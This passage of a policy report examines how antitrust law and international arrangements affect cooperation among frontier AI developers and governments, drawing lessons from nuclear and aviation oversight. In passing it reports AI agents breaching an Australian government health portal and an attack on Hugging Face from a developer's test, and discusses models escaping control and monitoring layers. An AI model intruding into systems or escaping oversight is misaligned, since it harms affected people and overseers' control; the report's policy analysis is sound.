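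Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, believes companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

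The case for an exemption is therefore strongest for a joint pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent one. Critics doubt the companies' motives even in this case, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Most of the experts the Chamber consulted opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help.

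### Four ways to reduce the legal risk

| Route | What it protects against | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department review letter | A federal challenge to the specific plan the department reviewed | Private lawsuits, state enforcement, changes to the plan |
| Agency guidance | Federal enforcement against the kinds of cooperation it describes | Private lawsuits, state enforcement, withdrawal of the guidance |
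| Statutory exemption | Federal antitrust claims, including private ones, over conduct it covers | Conduct outside its terms, foreign law, and state law unless Congress overrides it |
| Government mandate | Claims over what the law requires companies to do | Private agreements that go further, and foreign law |

A review letter would suit a defined project such as a joint testing programme. The companies describe their plan, and the department says whether it intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. Several of the Chamber's experts liked this approach, but one doubted whether today's agencies would handle it well.

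Guidance reaches more companies but may not last. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies last issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. One group suggested more lenient treatment for joint research by companies with a combined market share below 25 percent. The cooperation of the three largest frontier developers matters most, but their combined share would probably be too high to qualify.

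Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and neither a letter nor guidance binds them, though a court may find guidance persuasive. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the risk for some joint research, but Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial. The Act would suit joint testing much better than a promise to stop developing models.

State attorneys general can also sue. Foley & Lardner's *Why State AGs Belong On Every Antitrust Risk Checklist* (2026) reports that thirteen states will have new attorneys general in January, many of whom campaigned for more antitrust enforcement. But states may find it hard to win damages over delayed innovation. A federal court dismissed Michigan's case accusing oil companies of conspiring since 1979 to delay renewable energy, according to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026). The court found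 most of the alleged harms too indirect and rejected the state's theory of reduced innovation, but it did not decide that such a conspiracy would be lawful.

An exemption would protect companies from many more of these claims, but Congress would have to pass it. This is politically possible, since the Senate voted 77–22 in September for a bill to exempt parts of college sports. But one of the Chamber's experts fears that new technology would make an AI exemption obsolete, and agencies can amend guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law. An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider the exemption.

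A mandate is the best way to limit development, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private deal. It would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had already called in June for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and for automated AI research. Tam notes that some bills in Congress would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. Competitors can generally lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust law.

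Informal encouragement from officials does not exempt companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that tacit approval from government employees would not have protected oil companies that fixed prices. If the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves, as unnamed sources claim, the companies should get that request in writing and still ask for a review letter.

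### Guidance since October 2026

Woodward said in September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement for AI. No new antitrust guidance on AI safety appears to have followed by early December.

The Justice Department announced a task force on AI enforcement on 5 November. Woodward is its co-chair, and the Antitrust Division is a member, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. On 3 December the department issued a nine-page memo on AI and corporate compliance. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the memo explains how prosecutors will judge a company's own controls and creates no new legal obligations. The memo may help a company prepare for an investigation, but it does little to help rivals that want to cooperate.

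### European law

EU competition law could apply even if the companies never make a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) quotes a senior European Commission official who said, when discussing pricing algorithms, that enforcers can act against "concerted practices or information exchange". Developers that told each other when they planned to pause or release models could therefore face legal risk even if they promised nothing. However, EU law allows some agreements that restrict competition if they benefit consumers, the restrictions are necessary, and enough competition remains.

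Private damages claims can cost companies far more than a fine. In 2020 the European Commission fined several buyers of ethylene, a chemical used in plastics, a total of €260m for coordinating how they negotiated prices. By mid-2026 sellers were reportedly claiming more than €10bn in damages, almost 40 times the fines. A US exemption would not protect AI developers from similar claims in Europe, so an agreement on pace would need separate legal clearance there. Developers could reduce the risk by giving their timetables to a regulator instead of each other.

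## Cooperating when some governments are unwilling

Even if competition law let US developers agree on common safety rules, those rules would not bind developers in China, and other countries would have no say in them. AI accidents can still harm those countries. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. More than 20 governments have called for international oversight of frontier AI, but the United States and China, home to the leading developers, have not joined them.

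### Three reasons for refusing

Some governments refuse to cooperate because they fear falling behind rivals. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, said in November that US labs must keep a substantial lead because they are the country's "shield" against foreign AI (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026)). On this view, a rule that slowed US developers would weaken national defence.

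A government may also distrust inspection because foreign inspectors could pass a developer's training methods to a rival state, or use a critical report to damage the developer's business.

Other governments may want frontier models tested but have nobody who can test them, so they cannot carry out an agreement even if they sign it.

Each reason calls for a different remedy. A government that fears a race needs assurance that its rivals will bear similar burdens. One that distrusts inspectors needs limits on what they can see, and one without experts needs money and training. Governments do not always give their real reasons, so offering the matching remedy helps test whether the stated reason is the real one. If a government objects that inspections would expose its secrets, and still refuses after others agree to protect them, it probably has another reason.

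### Nuclear operators in rival states

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 damaged the reputation of nuclear operators everywhere, much as Three Mile Island had damaged that of US utilities. In May 1989, before the Cold War ended, about 140 delegates from 29 countries met in Moscow to launch the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The chairman of Britain's largest utility and the Soviet minister of atomic energy co-hosted the meeting.

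WANO reduced distrust by working mainly through operators instead of governments. It has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Like INPO, it keeps the results of its peer reviews confidential. It also introduced the reviews gradually, conducting the first in Hungary in 1992 and making them compulsory for members only in 2006. By 2010 every commercial nuclear plant in the world had received at least one.

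Getting inspectors into every plant was a considerable achievement, but it does not show that the plants became safer. In 2002, after a whistleblower alerted the Japanese government, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years. In 2008 TEPCO's own calculations suggested that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, far higher than the plant could withstand. TEPCO asked for more research instead of building new defences. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

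WANO's reviews focused on how people operated a plant, so its inspectors may never have examined the tsunami risk. If they had, they could only have tried to persuade TEPCO, because WANO lacked the regulatory backing that INPO had at Peach Bottom. Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. After the accident, WANO extended its reviews to plant design and emergency preparation.

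Governments review one another under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996. Each member state writes a report on how it meets its obligations, answers questions from other members, and discusses the report at a meeting about every three years. The convention has no inspectors or penalties, so a government that distrusts inspection can easily join, but that government largely controls what the others learn about it.

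Japan's case suggests that these reviews have limited influence. The convention requires members to separate their nuclear regulator effectively from bodies that promote nuclear power. Japan was a member from the start, but moved its regulator out of the economy ministry only in 2012, after the disaster. In 2015 members considered a Swiss proposal to strengthen the convention's requirements for plants, including existing ones. The United States and others opposed it, and members settled for a nonbinding declaration. The reviews may have led to smaller improvements, but it is hard to know whether national regulators would have made them anyway.

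### How the FAA rates foreign regulators

The FAA can put pressure on foreign governments without their consent. Since 1992 it has assessed whether other countries' aviation regulators meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. If a regulator falls short, the FAA places the country in Category 2. That country's airlines can continue their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and US airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers.

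| Country | Period in Category 2 | Time to regain the top rating |
|---|---|---|
| India | January 2014 to April 2015 | 14 months |
| Mexico | May 2021 to September 2023 | 28 months |
| Thailand | December 2015 to April 2025 | More than 9 years |

India hired more inspectors and Mexico changed its aviation law before they regained their ratings, so the pressure probably influenced both governments. Thailand took much longer to regain its rating. It had less to lose, because its national airline had stopped flying to the United States shortly before the downgrade. Three cases are too few to show that this caused the delay, since Thailand's regulator may have had more to fix.

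The ratings also help governments that lack capacity, because the FAA tells them which standards they have failed to meet. But the ratings measure only the regulator, and a better regulator does not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

Neither the nuclear arrangements nor the FAA's ratings had to overcome a race like the one in AI. A country that trains more aviation inspectors does not risk falling behind in a technology its armed forces depend on. The older regimes are therefore better evidence of how to overcome distrust and lack of capacity than of how to overcome rivalry.

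### What governments have signed

Governments were already divided before the incidents of 2026. At a Paris summit in February 2025, 61 countries, including China, signed a declaration on AI, but the United States and Britain declined (Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*). Vice President Vance warned the summit against regulation that could hold back AI's development.

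| Arrangement | Participants | Main content | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes (2024) | Ten countries and the EU | Cooperation on testing | China |
| Call for Control (21 September 2026) | 21 countries and the European Commission at launch | Asks for compulsory testing and a possible UN institution | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India |
| Paris appeal (9 November 2026) | Six countries, ten companies, four civil-society groups | Common testing framework, accountability, early warnings | United States, China, Britain; Google, Meta, xAI |
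| US-China dialogue (September 2026) | The two governments | Exchange of views and an incident channel | All other countries |

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the September statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes its three main requests. The statement calls on developers to submit to compulsory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. It calls on governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to consider creating an institution that would set standards, enable verification, and convene governments when AI reaches certain capability levels.

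The signatories also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted testing, which would address the lack of capacity. But the statement is not binding and does not define the capability levels. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission at the launch. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the statement by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

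On the day of the launch, the UN's scientific panel on AI published its own report on the Hugging Face attack. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, the panel recommended several layers of defence, an approach borrowed from aviation and nuclear power. Developers would limit the tools agents can use, log and monitor what the agents do, and be able to cut them off. A government could require all this without joining any international body.

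Some companies signed the Paris appeal even though their own government had not. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the signatory states. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed, as did smaller developers such as Mistral AI and Cohere. Of the six companies in the White House Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI are listed as signatories. The appeal states that no country or company can manage all of AI's risks alone, according to the text reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

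The French presidency's summary is more specific. Developers are to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, and a public directory would contain non-sensitive test results. The presidency announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews (2026). Britain's prime minister joined the meeting and offered UK AISI's expertise, and Japan's prime minister stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. Their participation suggests a government may help with technical work even if it does not sign the common text.

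The network of national AI institutes is the most practical place for that work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists its founders as Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU's AI Office. It can spread testing methods without giving any country access to another's secrets. But an institute can do little with those methods if it cannot get the models, and the White House has reportedly delayed even UK AISI's access.

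The US government prefers to let companies police themselves under the White House Accord. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a report that Trump said he and Chinese President Xi Jinping both wanted regulations. Trump may object less to rules than to an international body that could enforce them against American companies.

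### The dialogue between the United States and China

Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first US-China AI dialogue in September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November", while China's State Council said "in November" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

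UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the US and Chinese governments had chosen 27 November for their AI dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as upcoming. Both articles appeared before the 27th, so they do not establish whether it took place.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. They may have been able to agree on this because it does not require either country to build weaker models. Each country would also have difficulty checking that the other's armed forces complied.

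The incident channel could be useful for a similar reason. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, China might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick warning could prevent retaliation, and neither country would have to slow down its developers. But officials would have to decide what counts as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would count, and who in each country would answer.

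Paul Triolo, a specialist in China's technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would first need domestic rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. The US government cannot warn China about an incident that an American company has not reported to it. State laws and the federal task force's request for reports are a start, but Congress has not passed a national requirement. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary on the talks, 玉渊谭天 suggests that the two countries should also agree on deadlines for reports and consequences for missing them.

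Expectations for anything more ambitious are low. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the current US-China relationship allows. He points out that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so both have reason to fear restrictions.

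### Belfield's international agency and allied project

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed a much stronger arrangement in 2024. His International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether developers follow them, and help more countries benefit from AI. He modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear energy and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons. Combining oversight with help in benefiting from AI would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

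The agency would develop in stages. National institutes would first test models and share their findings, and then governments would agree on standards at regular summits. Monitoring would begin with published documents, move to remote checks of computer chips, and perhaps end with inspections of data centres. In one type of remote check, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which should reassure a government that distrusts inspectors.

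Access to the most advanced AI chips would also be the main incentive, since countries that did not follow the agency's standards could not import them. Belfield argues that the chip supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one because many of its steps each involve only one to three companies. The nuclear goods that governments control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Critics have objected that governments do not agree on the danger, that software is harder to inspect than uranium, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that testing will provide evidence of the danger, that training frontier models requires enormous physical data centres, and that most assessments consider the IAEA a success.

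His reply about data centres is the most convincing, although he acknowledges that his plan would become less attractive if better algorithms let developers train powerful models with fewer chips. The events of 2026 weaken his first reply, because they suggest that governments can agree on what happened and still disagree about how to regulate. The attack on Hugging Face was strong evidence of danger, but Bessent blamed it on OpenAI's management, and neither the United States nor China signed the September statement.

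The larger problem is that chip controls put pressure on countries that import chips. American companies design most of the advanced ones, so the United States could stay outside the agency without losing its supply. The Netherlands might have some influence over Washington, because only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. But by using that influence, the Dutch government would risk a serious dispute with an ally it depends on for defence.

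Chip controls would also have to include terms that China could meet. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Beijing opposed the new rules (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). These restrictions are meant to preserve the US lead, so China cannot get them lifted by accepting safety inspections. Bessent says China is ordering few of the chips it is still allowed to buy while it tries to produce its own. If it succeeds, threatening to withhold chips will no longer put pressure on China.

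Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. They would start with a pilot project, increase investment depending on its results, and gradually absorb other projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield argues that a joint project could be safer, more legitimate, and harder for outsiders to misuse than projects run by large companies or single governments.

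A single project would remove much of the commercial race among its members, because they could delay a model without losing customers to one another. No voluntary standard has managed this. But China might respond by speeding up its own work. The project's governments would also be overseeing a developer that they partly owned, so they would need an independent inspector with the power to stop it. The plan also depends on American leadership, and a government that asks its companies to withhold models from a close ally's testers seems unlikely to build the next model with that ally.

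### LaForge and Orr's plan for middle powers

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose a plan that does not require the US government's consent. According to PYMNTS, they argue that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members should open their combined markets only to AI companies that meet common safety requirements. These would include testing before deployment and independent audits. The countries would share testing facilities and a system for monitoring incidents, and would try to agree on limits for frontier AI before a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

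Like the FAA's ratings, the plan uses market access as pressure. Suppose a hypothetical developer earns $600m a year in profit from each of five markets, and meeting their common safety requirements would cost it $1bn a year in total. If only one market imposed the requirements, the developer would leave that market rather than comply. But if two did so together, leaving both would cost it $1.2bn, so it would comply. Now suppose all five also demand that it pause training, at a cost of $5bn. The developer would leave, because it would lose only $3bn in profit by doing so.

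Conditions on market access are much better suited to obtaining tests and audits than to limiting development. The EU already partly uses this approach by backing its safety duties with fines, and Meta still sells in Europe although it refused to sign the EU's code of practice.

The example also depends on the coalition holding together. A country that shuts out a leading model deprives its own companies of it, while competitors elsewhere keep using it. Each member would be tempted to make an exception, especially if the United States threatened tariffs. The FAA was in a stronger position because India and Mexico needed access to the American market more than the United States needed additional flights by their airlines. Japan and India, which the plan names as possible members, had not signed the September statement at its launch, though signing would have required little of them.

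Restrictions on sales would also do little to control open models, which people can download from abroad, or a developer's internal use of its models, as in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A coalition could make market access depend on how a company manages all its frontier models, including unreleased ones, but this would be harder to verify, and the company's home government might object.

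### What a coalition could do without the United States

Other countries can sometimes restrict a dangerous product before its home country does. After the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU on 12 March. The US regulator, the FAA, grounded it on 13 March. The FAA cited new evidence, so it was not necessarily responding to the other regulators, but they had already stopped the aircraft from flying in much of the world.

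An AI coalition could suspend the sale of a model after a serious accident. It would need its own experts to do this, since it might have to disagree with the developer and the US government. Sharing a testing centre would be cheaper than building one in each country and would give smaller states evidence that they could not obtain alone.

A coalition could also require companies that sell in its markets to report any incident that affects people there. After a breach like the one in Australia, the company would have to notify the affected country directly, even if the United States had no such rule. This requirement would be easier to enforce than one for access to unreleased models, because the victim would often have its own evidence of the intrusion.

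Testing before release would cause more conflict. A US developer could not satisfy the coalition if its own government forbade it to share a model with foreigners. The coalition could instead accept tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as long as it received a detailed report and could ask further questions. This would protect American secrets, but the Boeing 737 MAX is a reason not to rely entirely on the home country's regulator. Foreign regulators largely accepted the US certification of the plane, which missed design flaws that contributed to two fatal crashes.

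A partial coalition could not reliably stop a dangerous training run in the United States or China. It could make selling the resulting model less profitable, but a government that considers the model vital to its defence might pay for it anyway. To prevent such runs, the rest of the world depends on the two governments' own rules and any agreement between them.

### Whether restraint only helps rivals

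Bessent argues against restraint on the grounds that careful countries would fall behind careless ones. China would then have the most powerful models, and the United States would have weaker defences against them. He told CNBC that US companies must stay at the frontier to protect the country from cyberattacks by foreign AI. A coalition of middle powers could increase this risk if it slowed American developers while Chinese developers sold mainly at home and ignored its rules.

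Some kinds of restraint would shrink a country's lead more than others. Suppose US developers are nine months ahead of China and must hold every new model for 30 days of testing before release. Their lead in released models would shrink to about eight months, but the delays would not add up, because developers could train the next model while they waited. If they had to stop all training for 30 days every quarter, they would lose about four months a year, and China could catch up in a little over two years if it did not stop too.

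The argument is therefore strong against unilateral limits on training but weak against testing, incident reports and better containment, because a developer can adopt these three measures and keep most of its lead. Being ahead also does not protect a country from its own models, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A model that escapes its developer's control could help an adversary more than a month's delay would.

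Limits on training would require both the United States and China to take part, and each would need a way to check that the other had complied. Belfield's remote checks might eventually provide one. The incident channel could be a first step, because each government would learn whether the other reports failures promptly even when hiding them would be easier.
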